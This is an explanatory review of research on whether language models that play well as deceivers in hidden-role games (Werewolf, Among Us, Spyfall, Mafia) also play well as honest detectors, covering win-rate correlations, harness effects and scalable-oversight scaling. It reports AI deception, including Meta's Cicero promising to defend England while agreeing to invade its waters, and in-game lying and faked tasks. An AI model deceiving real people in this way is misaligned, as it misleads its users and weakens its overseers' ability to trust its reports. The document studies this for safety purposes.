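# Does a model's general capability predict how well it plays deceptive and honest roles?

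## What is being compared, and in which games?

Werewolf is a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers, who win by identifying the werewolves and voting them out. Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models play it and several similar games against each other. Roles are dealt again for each game, so a model such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro may be a werewolf posing as a villager in one game and a real villager trying to catch another model doing the same in the next. After enough games, it has a separate record for each side. Do models that do well on one side also do well on the other? If so, is that because deceiving and catching deceivers draw on the same skill, or only because a strong model is good at most things?

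Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, gives a safety reason for comparing deceptive and honest roles. Game Arena is a platform from Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle on which models compete at chess, poker and Werewolf. A model's games as a werewolf show how well it can manipulate, and its games as a villager show how well it might guard against manipulation by others. Models that get better at lying may also get better at detecting lies, but one ability could instead improve faster than the other.

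### One round of Werewolf

Andrew Plotkin learned Mafia in 1997, replaced its gangsters with werewolves, and wrote up the rules of Werewolf in *A Mind Game*. The version in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has eight players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. Suppose Ada and Ben are the werewolves and Cleo is the seer.

At night the werewolves, Ada and Ben, learn who their partner is and agree to kill Dan. Cleo, the seer, checks one player and learns that Ben is a werewolf. The doctor picks one player to protect but doesn't choose Dan, so in the morning Dan is dead. The survivors then talk, and anyone may lie. If Cleo announces what she knows, the werewolves will almost certainly kill her that night, and Ada could claim to be the seer and report a false result. So Cleo only hints. Ben points out how quiet Eve has been, a majority votes her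 out, and her card shows she was a villager. Then night falls again. The villagers win when both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win once they are as many as the villagers. With eight players and a doctor who never protects the right person, the villagers lose after two wrong votes.

Werewolf is usually described as a game between an informed minority, the werewolves, and an uninformed majority, the villagers. The werewolves have an advantage even without skill. If every vote removed a living player at random, and the seer and doctor had no effect, the villagers would win 8 games in 35, or about 23%. A model that wins 60% of its games as a werewolf and 40% as a villager may therefore well be more skilled as a villager. Because raw win rates in different roles are not comparable, it makes more sense to compare a model with other models in the same role. A role-conditioned rating counts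 only the games in which a model held a given role.

Three other games come up often in this research:

- Mafia is the same game with gangsters for werewolves and, in most versions, a detective for the seer.
- Among Us, originally a video game, adds a map: crewmates walk around it doing small jobs, impostors kill them when nobody is looking, and the crewmates can win by voting out the impostors or by finishing the jobs.
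- Spyfall turns the information around, since everyone except the spy knows a secret location, and the spy has to bluff through the others' questions while working out where they all are.

### What the roles demand

A player in a deceptive role (werewolf, mafioso, impostor, spy) wins by hiding their identity or misleading others. A player in an honest role (villager, detective, crewmate) belongs to the cooperating side. Playing these roles well takes at least four abilities: misleading people, detection (working out who is deceiving), disclosure (getting others to believe you when you already know who is lying), and competence at tasks that involve no deception, such as finding the way around a map.

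A win rate can reflect general competence more than skill at deceiving or at detecting deception. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of Among Us inside Minecraft, with six crewmates and two impostors. In one set of 192 matches, the crewmates won 105, 98 by finishing their jobs and 7 by voting out the impostors. Their win rate in that setting mostly measures how well they get jobs done, so it is a poor measure of skill at spotting liars.

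The deceptive side has the same problem. Ahn and colleagues normally gave each player a text record of where everyone was last seen. When they took this away from the impostors and left them only a first-person view, the impostors killed nobody in ten games. They could still lie as well as before, but they could no longer find anyone. They won one of the ten games because impostors also win when time runs out.

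Both honest and deceptive roles can require concealment and deduction. In Werewolf, the seer spends much of the game hiding her identity while the werewolves try to work out who she is. In Spyfall, the spy has to deduce the location from other players' hints. Under these rules, a model's records in honest and deceptive roles partly reflect the same skills.

### Lying, deceiving and being willing to

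Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had models play a text version of the game with five crewmates and two impostors, and they separate lying from deception. Lying, for them, is intentionally stating something false. Deception is any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead others and gain an advantage. An impostor who steers a meeting towards another player's perfectly real movements deceives without lying. (Their example of lying without deception is hallucination, a model's confident invention of facts, which fits badly with the word "intentionally".)

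Much of the deception in these games is nonverbal. Ahn and colleagues counted 2,194 cases of impostors pretending to do a crewmate's job in their 192 matches, compared with 692 made-up alibis.

Whether a language model intends anything is contested. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, try to avoid the question by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They look for regular patterns of behaviour, without requiring that a system literally have beliefs or goals. This definition seems more usable for hidden-role games than one that requires intent, because the false impression of innocence a werewolf creates serves an outcome that the rules specify.

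A comparison should also separate capability, which is how well a model deceives when it tries, from propensity, which is how readily it deceives when it could. A model playing a werewolf loses if it confesses on the first morning, even if it is good at lying, so a poor record in deceptive roles may reflect unwillingness as much as lack of skill. A model's propensity to deceive does not always match what its developer wanted. Park and colleagues describe Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy and trained to be largely honest. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then told England it would defend England against any invasion there.

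### The model and the software around it

A language model only produces text, so to play Werewolf it needs software that supplies the rules and a record of the game so far, hides its private information from the other players, and turns its replies into moves. The backbone model is the language model (or vision-language model, which also takes in images) that makes a player's decisions. The harness is everything around it: prompts, memory, planning steps and other software.

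Ahn and colleagues built a harness with five parts that they could change one at a time. The parts govern what map information a player gets, whether its memory is a log of recent steps or a running set of beliefs about each player, whether it plans ahead, whether it reflects after meetings, and how much tactical advice its prompt contains. In one comparison, they changed only the crewmates' memory and planning. With GPT-4.1-mini in every seat, the impostors' win rate fell from 60% to 25%. With Qwen3.6-27B in every seat, the same change raised it from 44% to 52%. Each win rate comes from 48 matches, so chance could easily explain the Qwen difference but not the GPT difference.

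Ahn and colleagues compared twelve backbone models under the same set of harness configurations and found impostor win rates from 36.5% to 70.8%. A single change of harness had shifted the impostor win rate in GPT-4.1-mini's games by about as much as this gap between the worst and best models.

Studies that compare models usually keep the harness fixed for this reason. In Game Arena, every model gets the same kind of event log, the same task description, and the same instruction to put the team's victory above its own survival. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a fixed harness can still suit one model or role better than another.

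### Ratings and general capability

Many of the studies turn wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, the probability that A wins is

p = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

In the Elo system, a player rated 1600 is expected to beat a player rated 1500 64% of the time. Only the difference between the ratings matters. After each game, the ratings change more if the result was more surprising. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso start every model at 1500 and compare an impostor's rating with the average rating of the crewmates it faces. With their settings, an impostor rated 1600 gains about 11.5 points if it beats crewmates averaging 1500 and drops about 20.5 if it loses. They compute a "deception Elo" from each model's games as impostor and a "detection Elo" from its games as crewmate. The detection Elo measures slightly more than detection,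 since crewmates in their version of the game can also win by finishing tasks.

General capability means how well a model does across many unrelated tasks. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they use stand-ins such as ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings much as game results are turned into player ratings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that these voters tend to favour long answers and flattery. If so, the ratings may already partly measure the persuasiveness that a model needs to play a werewolf.

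The other common stand-in is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying idea, which is to place models and benchmarks on a single scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability C should score

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

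on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. This is the Elo formula in other units, with a test in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark with a steep slope, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% as a model's index goes from 140 to 150. On WeirdML, which is equally difficult but has a shallower slope, it rises only from 39% to 59%.

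The scale is arbitrary and has no upper limit. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the highest score as of November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's data from September 2026 also include small models from 2023, such as LLaMA-7B at 96, and one outlier at 54. Most models in the game studies score in the middle: Llama 3.3 70B at 127, Phi-4 at 131, and Gemini 3 Flash at 152.

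A model with a high index can still fall short on some tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Reading a correlation

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. On a graph where each model is a point, with its record in honest roles on one axis and its record in deceptive roles on the other, r is +1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, near 0 if they form a shapeless cloud, and negative if one record falls as the other rises. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one record that goes along with variation in the other. Ahn and colleagues' twelve models gave an r of +0.71, so that share is about half. With only twelve models, that result is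 compatible with a true r anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

The models' range of capability matters as much as their number. In Epoch AI's September data, the models with index scores range from 143 to 153 in the Game Arena study and from about 127 to 147 in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's study, twice the spread. When models are nearly equal in strength, luck and small quirks account for more of the differences between them, so any correlation with general capability shrinks, an effect called range restriction.

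A correlation also doesn't measure the levels of two ratings, so it can't show whether one is rising faster than the other. Suppose every improvement in models added 100 points to their deception rating and 20 to their detection rating. The two ratings would correlate perfectly, even though deception gained 80 points on detection each time.

### Three possible answers

The same ability may serve both roles. A werewolf has to model what a villager knows and will find plausible in order to fool them, and a villager has to model the werewolf in much the same way to catch it. If so, models would rank the same in both roles, apart from luck.

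The roles may instead draw on different abilities. Inventing a consistent false story is a different task from noticing an inconsistency in someone else's, and training might improve one without affecting the other. A model's record as a werewolf would then be a weak predictor of its record as a villager, at least among models of similar general capability.

The third possibility is that models have a common ability plus skills specific to each role. Benchmarks in other fields show a similar pattern. Before Fable 5.2 came out, Lee compared two models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Both are strong general models, but GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. In hidden-role games, a similar reversal would reflect role-specific skill, the part of a model's performance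 in a role that its general capability does not predict.

A correlation of 0.7 is not enough to choose between the first answer and the third. It leaves about half of the variation unexplained, which might be role-specific skill or noise from too few games. One way to tell is to rerun the games and check whether the same models depart from expectation in the same direction.

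## Do models that win as deceivers also win on the honest side?

Models that win as deceivers usually win on the honest side too, as long as the comparison includes both weak and strong models. The most direct evidence is a tournament that Ahn and colleagues ran in their Minecraft version of Among Us. Every team was uniform, with a single model controlling both impostors or all six crewmates. Each of the twelve models played as the impostors against all twelve as crewmates, including itself. Each pairing met eight times, for a total of 1,152 matches, with 96 per model on each side.

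The crewmates used one harness in half of the matches and another in the other half. With the belief-tracking harness, a crewmate keeps a running set of beliefs about every other player and decides what to do one step at a time. With the planning harness, it keeps only a log of recent steps but follows a longer plan. The impostors' harnesses varied too, in the same way for every model. Adding up the match results gives these win rates, in percent:

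| Model | As impostors | As crewmates | As crewmates, belief-tracking harness | As crewmates, planning harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 | 82.3 | 85 | 79 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.7 | 56.3 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65.6 | 78.1 | 79 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.4 | 63.5 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.3 | 34.4 | 2 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 57.3 | 22.9 | 25 | 21 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.2 | 44.8 | 50 | 40 |
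| Gemma 4 31B | 51.0 | 43.8 | 73 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.0 | 42.7 | 44 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.9 | 25.0 | 25 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.5 | 5.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 36.5 | 47.9 | 58 | 38 |

Gemini 3 Flash came first as both impostor and crewmate. Qwen3.5-9B came last as crewmate and tied for last as impostor. Across all twelve models, the two win rates correlate at r = +0.71.

A model's record as an impostor doesn't always match its record as a crewmate. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 did about equally well as impostors, but GPT-4.1-mini's crews won 64% of their matches and GPT-5's won 23%. Each win rate comes from 96 matches, so chance could shift it by roughly ten points either way, which is too little to explain a gap of about 40 points. Gemma 4 26B-A4B tied for the worst record as an impostor but had the fifth-best as a crewmate.

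### What twelve models can establish

The 1,152 matches make each model's win rates fairly precise, but the correlation still rests on only twelve points. A confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. The usual method, from the statistician Ronald Fisher, first converts r to a scale that has no upper or lower limit:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

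On this scale, chance errors roughly follow a bell curve with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For r = 0.71, z is 0.887. With twelve models the standard error is 1/3, so the 95% interval for z is 0.887 ± 1.96/3, or 0.234 to 1.540. Converted back to r, the interval is 0.23 to 0.91.

The interval for the correlation, 0.23 to 0.91, excludes zero, so models that do well as impostors probably also tend to do well as crewmates, but the strength of the relationship is unclear. At a correlation of 0.91, a model's record in one role would account for 83% of the variation in the other, and there would be little reason to test both. But at 0.23 it would account for only 5%, and a model's record as an impostor would barely help predict its record as a crewmate. Estimating the correlation to within about 0.1 either way would take around a hundred models.

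Even this interval is probably too narrow. Fisher's method treats the models as independent samples, but five of the twelve come from Google, three from OpenAI and three from Alibaba's Qwen series. Models from the same company are likely to share training data and methods, so these twelve provide less information than twelve unrelated models would.

The result also depends on the models at the extremes. Without Qwen3.5-9B, r falls to 0.59 and the interval just reaches zero. Some of that model's failures had little to do with skill at deceiving and showed a general confusion that would probably make it lose in any role. In one meeting, as an impostor named James, it answered a claim that James was dead with "I am James, I am the Imposter". In another match, it called off a kill because it saw two witnesses who weren't in the game. In a third, its two impostors voted against each other.

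Leaving out Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as well reduces the correlation among the remaining nine models to 0.23. Removing the best and worst performers nearly always lowers a correlation (an effect called range restriction), so the low figure doesn't show that the true relationship is weak. But most of the 0.71 correlation comes from two models that were very good in both roles and one that was very bad in both. For models in the middle, the impostor record was a poor predictor of the crewmate record.

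### Does the backbone matter more than the role?

Ahn and colleagues conclude from the correlation that the backbone model matters more than role-specific capabilities. One way to make this precise is to suppose that each record is the sum of two parts: a component that the model brings to both roles, and a component specific to the role, equally variable in each. The correlation then equals the shared component's share of the variation in either record. (Squaring r answers a different question, namely how well one record predicts the other when both reflect the shared component imperfectly.)

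Under this statistical model, their conclusion holds if the true r is above 0.5. The observed value is, but the interval extends well below 0.5. The test also counts luck as role-specific, which biases it slightly against their conclusion. So their conclusion is more likely right than wrong, but twelve models are too few to settle it.

A bigger problem is that a backbone model's crewmate record depends on the harness. GPT-5-mini's crews won 2% of their matches with the belief-tracking harness and 67% with the planning harness, while Gemma 4 31B's crews won 73% with belief tracking and 15% with planning. Across the twelve models, the two crewmate records correlate at only 0.47. A model's impostor record correlates at 0.48 with its crewmate record under belief tracking and at 0.76 with its crewmate record under planning. So a model's crewmate record with one harness predicted its crewmate record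 with the other no better than its impostor record did. All three correlations have wide intervals, but the differences for GPT-5-mini and Gemma 4 31B, each over 48 matches per harness, are far too large to be chance.

This complicates the claim that the backbone matters most. Some backbones, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, did about equally well with either crewmate harness. For others, the fit between model and harness mattered more than any ability the model had in both roles. Averaging over the two harnesses hides this difference. A study with only one harness would have ranked GPT-5-mini's crews either tied for last or third from the top, depending on which harness it used.

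The effect of a harness can also depend on the opponents. Ahn and colleagues ran a separate experiment, an ablation, to test the parts of the harness. In it, the same change to the crewmates' memory and planning more than halved impostor wins when GPT-4.1-mini filled every seat. In the tournament, GPT-4.1-mini's crews played against all twelve models and did about equally well with both harnesses, at 63% and 65%. The ablation also used a wider set of impostor harnesses, so either the opponents or their harnesses could explain the difference.

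Even with the backbone and harness fixed, settings such as reasoning effort can change the results. When Ahn and colleagues reran 24 of GPT-5-mini's impostor matches with reasoning effort set to high, its win rate fell from 58% to 21%. It put off kills until there were no witnesses, which gave the crewmates time to finish their jobs. The 37-point drop is slightly larger than the gap between the tournament's best and worst impostors.

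General capability doesn't obviously explain the shared component either. Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5 at 150 and Gemini 3 Flash at 152, yet GPT-5's crews won 23% of their matches and Gemini 3 Flash's won 82%. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the main divide is between closed models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Closed models did better on average in both roles, by about ten points. But Kimi K2.5, an open model, had the second-best impostor record, and three of the six closed models did worse as crewmates than five of the six open ones.

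### What a win in Among Us measures

In the ablation, crewmates nearly always won by finishing their tasks. When GPT-4.1-mini filled every seat, its crews won 55 matches, all of them that way. If the tournament followed the same pattern, its crewmate win rates reflect how well models navigate the map and complete tasks more than how well they detect impostors.

The same skills may help impostors, who have to get to the right place and act as a working crewmate would to fake a job. Ahn and colleagues found that the three models with the best impostor records faked jobs an average of 12.6 times per match, compared with 1.9 times for the three with the worst. The two strongest Gemini models did this most, 15 to 18 times per match, and they also had the best records when they did the jobs for real.

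Kimi K2.5 relied more on talking. It faked a job only 3.8 times per match, and about 43% of its deceptive acts were false statements in meetings, such as accusing someone else. It was nearly as successful as Gemini 3 Flash when playing an impostor, but it won only 56% of its matches as a crewmate, compared with Gemini's 82%. We would expect this pattern if competence at tasks explained much of the correlation, but results from three models are only weak evidence.

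A training experiment gives more direct evidence that a model can win more often as a crewmate without getting better at detecting impostors. Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate successful crewmates and then tested it against fixed impostors. One version learned from everything crewmates did in matches they won. Against impostors running on Qwen3.5-27B, its win rate rose from 13% to 50%, mainly because it finished jobs, but it still voted out only 19% of the impostors, the same as before training. Another version learned only from correct votes against impostors. It voted out 38% of them but won only 25% of its matches. Each of these figures comes from 16 matches, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

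Ahn and colleagues recognise much of this. Their result seems to conflict with that of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who found one model stronger as an impostor and another stronger as a crewmate in a text version of Among Us. Ahn and colleagues suggest that a contrast between two models may not hold across a dozen. They also suggest that Minecraft may favour generally capable models in both roles, because both sides have to move around, do tasks and follow the conversation. This second explanation is a reason to expect a lower correlation in games that consist only of talk.

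They also warn that some behaviour they label as deception, including the faked jobs, may just be effective play, and that their measurements apply only to deception within the game. Both sides depended on the text record of everyone's position. The harness could vary in many more ways than they tried, such as by giving players personalities.

In a thesis covering more than 8,700 games of Among Us and 21 model families, Mirakhor (2026) found a different mismatch between wins and skills. At fixed points during meetings, Mirakhor asked the players what they believed, and used the answers to measure detection, deception and influence separately. Ratings based on wins tracked how well crewmates detected impostors, but did not track at all how well impostors deceived crewmates. Since wins mostly fail to reflect detection in one version of Among Us and fail to reflect deception in another, a correlation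 between win rates in the two roles is weak evidence about whether skill at deceiving and skill at detecting are correlated.

### Weaknesses that cost a model games in both roles

In Spyfall, which has no map, the weakest model also lost in both roles for reasons that had little to do with deception. *Multicultural Spyfall* (Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) had six models play 9,000 matches in English, Indonesian, Chinese and Egyptian Arabic. The secret was a generic location (such as a beach), a real local place, or a local dish. In each match, one model played the spy and another played all four non-spies.

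Spy win rates followed the models' overall ratings, from Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top to Llama 3.1 8B at the bottom. This is partly circular, because each model played as the spy in half of the matches behind its rating. Even if the spy and non-spy records were unrelated and varied equally, each would correlate at about 0.71 with the average of the two.

Comparing the two roles directly is a fairer check. Wibowo and colleagues give separate win rates for one setting, Egyptian food, which they ran three times with about 600 matches each. Averaged over the three runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 59% of its matches as the spy and 83% as the non-spies, while Llama 3.1 8B won 10% and 12%. Across the six models, the correlation between spy and non-spy win rates is about 0.95. Without Llama it falls to 0.77, with a 95% interval from about −0.35 to 0.98, which is too wide to show whether the two win rates are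 related among the remaining five models.

Formatting failures and revealed secrets explain Llama's results. Players had to answer in a strict machine-readable format, and a team forfeited the match if its player failed to do so. Forfeits ended 19% of all matches, and Llama was responsible for 71% of them. It also named the secret outright in as many as 37% of its Indonesian matches as the non-spies. Wibowo and colleagues argue that a model unable to follow the format deserves to lose, since this shows limited capability. That seems reasonable for a general benchmark, but it is a problem when testing whether good deceivers are also good detectors, because forfeits raise the correlation without measuring either skill.

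Wins on the honest side were also a poor measure of detection. Of the 4,091 matches the non-spies won, 71% ended with the spy guessing the secret wrongly and 11% with the spy forfeiting. The non-spies voted out the spy in only 18%. Across all settings, fewer than 25% of Qwen3-8B's votes were for the spy, which is worse than picking one of the other four players at random, but it won 73% of its non-spy matches in the Egyptian food setting. A non-spy team can win by giving hints too vague for the spy to work out the secret, even if nobody on the team can tell who the spy is.

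The two Gemini models were better at identifying the spy. About 70% of their votes went to the spy, and more than a quarter of their non-spy wins came from votes. So the strongest models in this group had both a good spy record and good detection. The pattern was less regular among the mid-ranked models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's spies got the other side to vote out an innocent player in 6.5% of matches, and Gemma 3 12B's spies did so in 5.9%, but the higher-rated Qwen3-30B's did so in only 0.7%.

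There is better evidence that general capability predicts a model's overall Spyfall rating. Five of the six models also have Chatbot Arena ratings, and those five rank in the same order on both. Two random orderings of five models would match 1 time in 120. Qwen3-30B and Gemma 3 12B were too close in Spyfall to rank with confidence, so the match is slightly lucky. The Spyfall rating also combines both roles, so this agreement doesn't show whether capability helps spies and non-spies equally.

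### Many games, few models

Playing more games doesn't make up for having few models. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* ran 90,720 rounds of a short word game, but with only nine models. Three of the four players receive the same word, and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. The players describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Models' win rates as the impostor ranged from 27.8% to 69.0%.

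Models that were better at identifying the impostor tended to have better outcomes (r ≈ 0.61, p = 0.17). If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would still turn up about one time in six. For nine models, an r of 0.61 would normally give a p-value of about 0.08, so Fu may have used fewer models for this comparison or a different test. Even with all nine, the 95% interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.91. Ninety thousand games already give very precise results for the nine models, so adding a tenth model would narrow that interval more than playing another ninety thousand games.

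If the correlation includes games in which a model held the majority word, part of the relationship is built in, because that side wins by identifying the impostor. Fu found a closer relationship (r about 0.87) between a model's centrality in the network of votes and how efficient its coalitions were. This suggests that influence over other players' votes, which is useful on both sides, may matter at least as much as recognising the impostor.

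### Strong models in mixed teams

The tournaments in Minecraft and Spyfall gave each team a single model. In Game Arena's Werewolf games, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used mixed teams, whose members ran on different models. This makes it harder to see what one model contributes, since a good villager can lose because of five bad teammates. To compensate, they ran 31,472 games with eight models. If they dealt the seats evenly, each model was a werewolf about 7,900 times and a seer about 3,900 times, so chance would shift even a seer's win rate by only about 1.6 points either way.

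Their ratings split each model's performance into contributions from the roles of werewolf, villager, seer and doctor. Each contribution is based on how the model's win rate in that role compares with other models' in the same role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had positive contributions on both sides, while GPT-5 mini had strongly negative contributions in every role. The models in between varied more by role. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had negative contributions as the seer.

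The seer is on the honest side, so this weakness isn't a simple difference between honest and deceptive play. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the two models had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion. Ordinary villagers might not have this problem, because they have no private information to share. Pooling seers and villagers into one honest-side win rate would hide much of the weakness, because there are four villagers for every seer.

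They also estimated what would happen if a different model took over one seat, by comparing the win rates of line-ups that differed only in that seat:

- Putting in Gemini 3 Pro improved the team in every role, whichever model it replaced.
- Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 also improved a team, except when they replaced Gemini 3 Pro.
- GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning generally made a team worse.
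- For Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect was mixed and seemed to depend on the role.

As in the Minecraft result, the top models were strong on both sides, the bottom models were weak on both, and the role mattered most for models in the middle. The pattern is more impressive here in one respect, because these eight models are much closer in general capability than the Spyfall models, and none of them failed at basic tasks as Llama 3.1 8B did. Performance still differed substantially, with Gemini 3 Pro 151 points above GPT-5 mini on an Elo scale that pools all roles. At that gap, Gemini's team would be expected to win about 70% of decisive comparisons when the two were on opposing teams.

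In Werewolf, the rules also affect what a model's record in honest roles measures. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first tried a standard version with Gemini 3 Pro in all eight seats, and the villagers won 73% of 500 games. They had found a strategy that was very hard to beat, in which the seer reveals herself immediately and the doctor protects her every night. Under those rules, a model's record as a villager, seer or doctor would depend heavily on whether it knew this strategy. Under the final rules, doctors can't protect themselves or protect the same player two nights running, nobody dies after a tied vote, and players take turns speaking and voting first. With these changes, the villagers won 57% of games and had to rely more on persuasion and deduction.

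Votes didn't help separate detection from the rest of honest play. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured how precisely each model's votes identified its opponents, and all the models scored about 0.65, even those with very different win rates. They attribute this to conformity, as players settle on a target during the discussion and then mostly vote together. A player who has privately identified a werewolf may vote for someone else to avoid attracting attention.

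## Does added capability help deceivers or honest players more?

Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger models did better as impostors in Among Us but hardly any better as crewmates. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues found that stronger models did better in both roles of Mafia and improved faster as villagers. The disagreement probably comes partly from how the two studies formed teams and partly from the games and models they chose.

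A correlation between roles, such as the +0.71 in the Minecraft tournament, can't show which rating rises faster. The relevant quantity is the slope, which is the number of points a role-conditioned rating rises for each point of general capability. For a straight line fitted to a group of models,

slope = r × (spread of role ratings / spread of capability),

where r is the correlation between the role rating and capability, and spread means the standard deviation. Suppose capability correlates at 0.7 with the ratings in both roles, but the deceptive ratings are spread twice as widely. Then each gain in capability adds twice as many points in the deceptive role. So if a study's design squeezes the ratings in one role closer together, capability will look less useful in that role, whatever the models' actual skills.

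### Among Us: gains for impostors

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso filled the seven seats in each game at random from a pool of 18 models, so nearly all the teams were mixed. With an even draw over the 2,054 games, each model would have been an impostor about 230 times and a crewmate about 570 times. The models received the rules but no examples or suggested tactics.

The deception Elo starts from E, the chance of winning that the Elo formula gives an impostor against the crewmates' average rating. After the game, the impostor's rating Ri changes to

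Ri + 32(S − E),

where S is 1 if the impostors won and 0 if they lost. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define the detection Elo "similarly", which presumably means comparing each crewmate with the average impostor and setting S to 1 when the crew wins. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the games to see how much the ratings depended on luck.

About half of the models were trained with reinforcement learning on tasks, which rewards a model for succeeding at them and often teaches it to reason at length before it answers. This group included DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode. Reasoning models like these had much higher deception ratings than the rest, but as crewmates they did about as well as smaller models and models without this training.

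When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso plotted each model's deception rating against its detection rating, most of the reasoning models lay above a line of slope 1 drawn through the averages. In other words, their advantage as impostors was larger than their advantage as crewmates. Release dates gave a similar picture. Deception ratings rose between early 2024 and spring 2025, while detection ratings showed no such trend. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress at the frontier favours deception over detection. (Whether the reasoning training itself causes the gap is a separate question.)

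Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also ran 400 games between two models, Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-4, with about 15 billion. In each game, one model played all the impostors and one played all the crewmates, with 100 games for each of the four combinations, including each model against itself. Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor and Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. The researchers see this as further evidence that larger models are relatively better at deceiving.

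### Mafia: larger gains for villagers

Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Engels and colleagues used Mafia as a simple case of an overseer trying to catch a deceiver. Their version has one mafioso and five villagers, with no detective or doctor. Each day, every surviving player speaks once in each of three rounds, in random order within each round, and then the players vote. The mafioso wins when only one villager is left.

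The villagers therefore get two votes. If each vote removed a random player, they would win 38% of games that open with a day and 47% of games that open with a night. To do better, they have to use information from the conversation. In one game where Gemini 2.0 Flash played every role, a villager called Emma described how she would behave if she were the mafioso and asked Mary, the real mafioso, what she would do differently. Mary avoided the question by objecting that any answer would make her look more suspicious.

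Engels and colleagues had 14 models play against each other in every combination of roles, with one model playing all five villagers in each game. They used the win rates from all the pairings to fit two ratings for each model, one as the mafioso and one as the villagers. Both ratings are on the same scale, so their slopes against general capability can be compared directly.

Their measure of general capability was a model's Chatbot Arena rating, which ranged from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o. They expected the rating in a game, R, to depend on general capability, g, in three stages:

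- R = R₁ when g is at or below g₁
- R = R₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- R = R₂ when g is at or above g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play at all, as most toddlers are at chess, and getting slightly stronger doesn't help. Above g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows, as two perfect players do at noughts and crosses. Between the two thresholds, each point of general capability adds α points in the game, where

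α = (R₂ − R₁)/(g₂ − g₁).

A game might not show all three stages among the models tested. Engels and colleagues fitted a straight line and added a plateau only if, by a standard statistical criterion, it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. In Mafia, both ratings rose roughly in a straight line, and the villagers' line was steeper.

The paper plots the two lines but doesn't give their slopes as numbers, so it is hard to judge how large the difference is. If the slopes were 1.5 for villagers and 1 for the mafioso, for example, moving both sides from models with a general rating of 1200 to models rated 1400 would raise the villagers' rating by 300 points and the mafioso's by 200. If the two sides were evenly matched before the change, the villagers' expected win rate would rise from 50% to 64%, even though the mafioso had also improved.

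Eleven of the 14 models come from Google or from Meta's Llama series, so they provide less independent evidence than 14 unrelated models would. A full set of pairings is still a good design for comparing slopes, because every model meets the same opponents in both roles.

### How mixed teams dilute individual skill

The difference in team size could explain much of the conflict between the two papers, though neither discusses it. In the 18-model Among Us tournament, a model played as one of two impostors or one of five crewmates, so a strong crewmate had much less influence on the result than a strong impostor.

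Suppose each model is equally skilled in both roles, and a team's strength is the average of its members' skills. A model 100 points better than average raises the average of two impostors by 50 points, but that of five crewmates by only 20. The deception Elo formula compares an impostor's own rating with the crewmates' average and ignores the other impostor's rating. Over many games, the model's rating will therefore settle about 50 points above average as an impostor and, if the detection formula works the same way, about 20 above average as a crewmate. Crewmate ratings would have only 40% of the spread of impostor ratings, even though skill varied equally in both roles.

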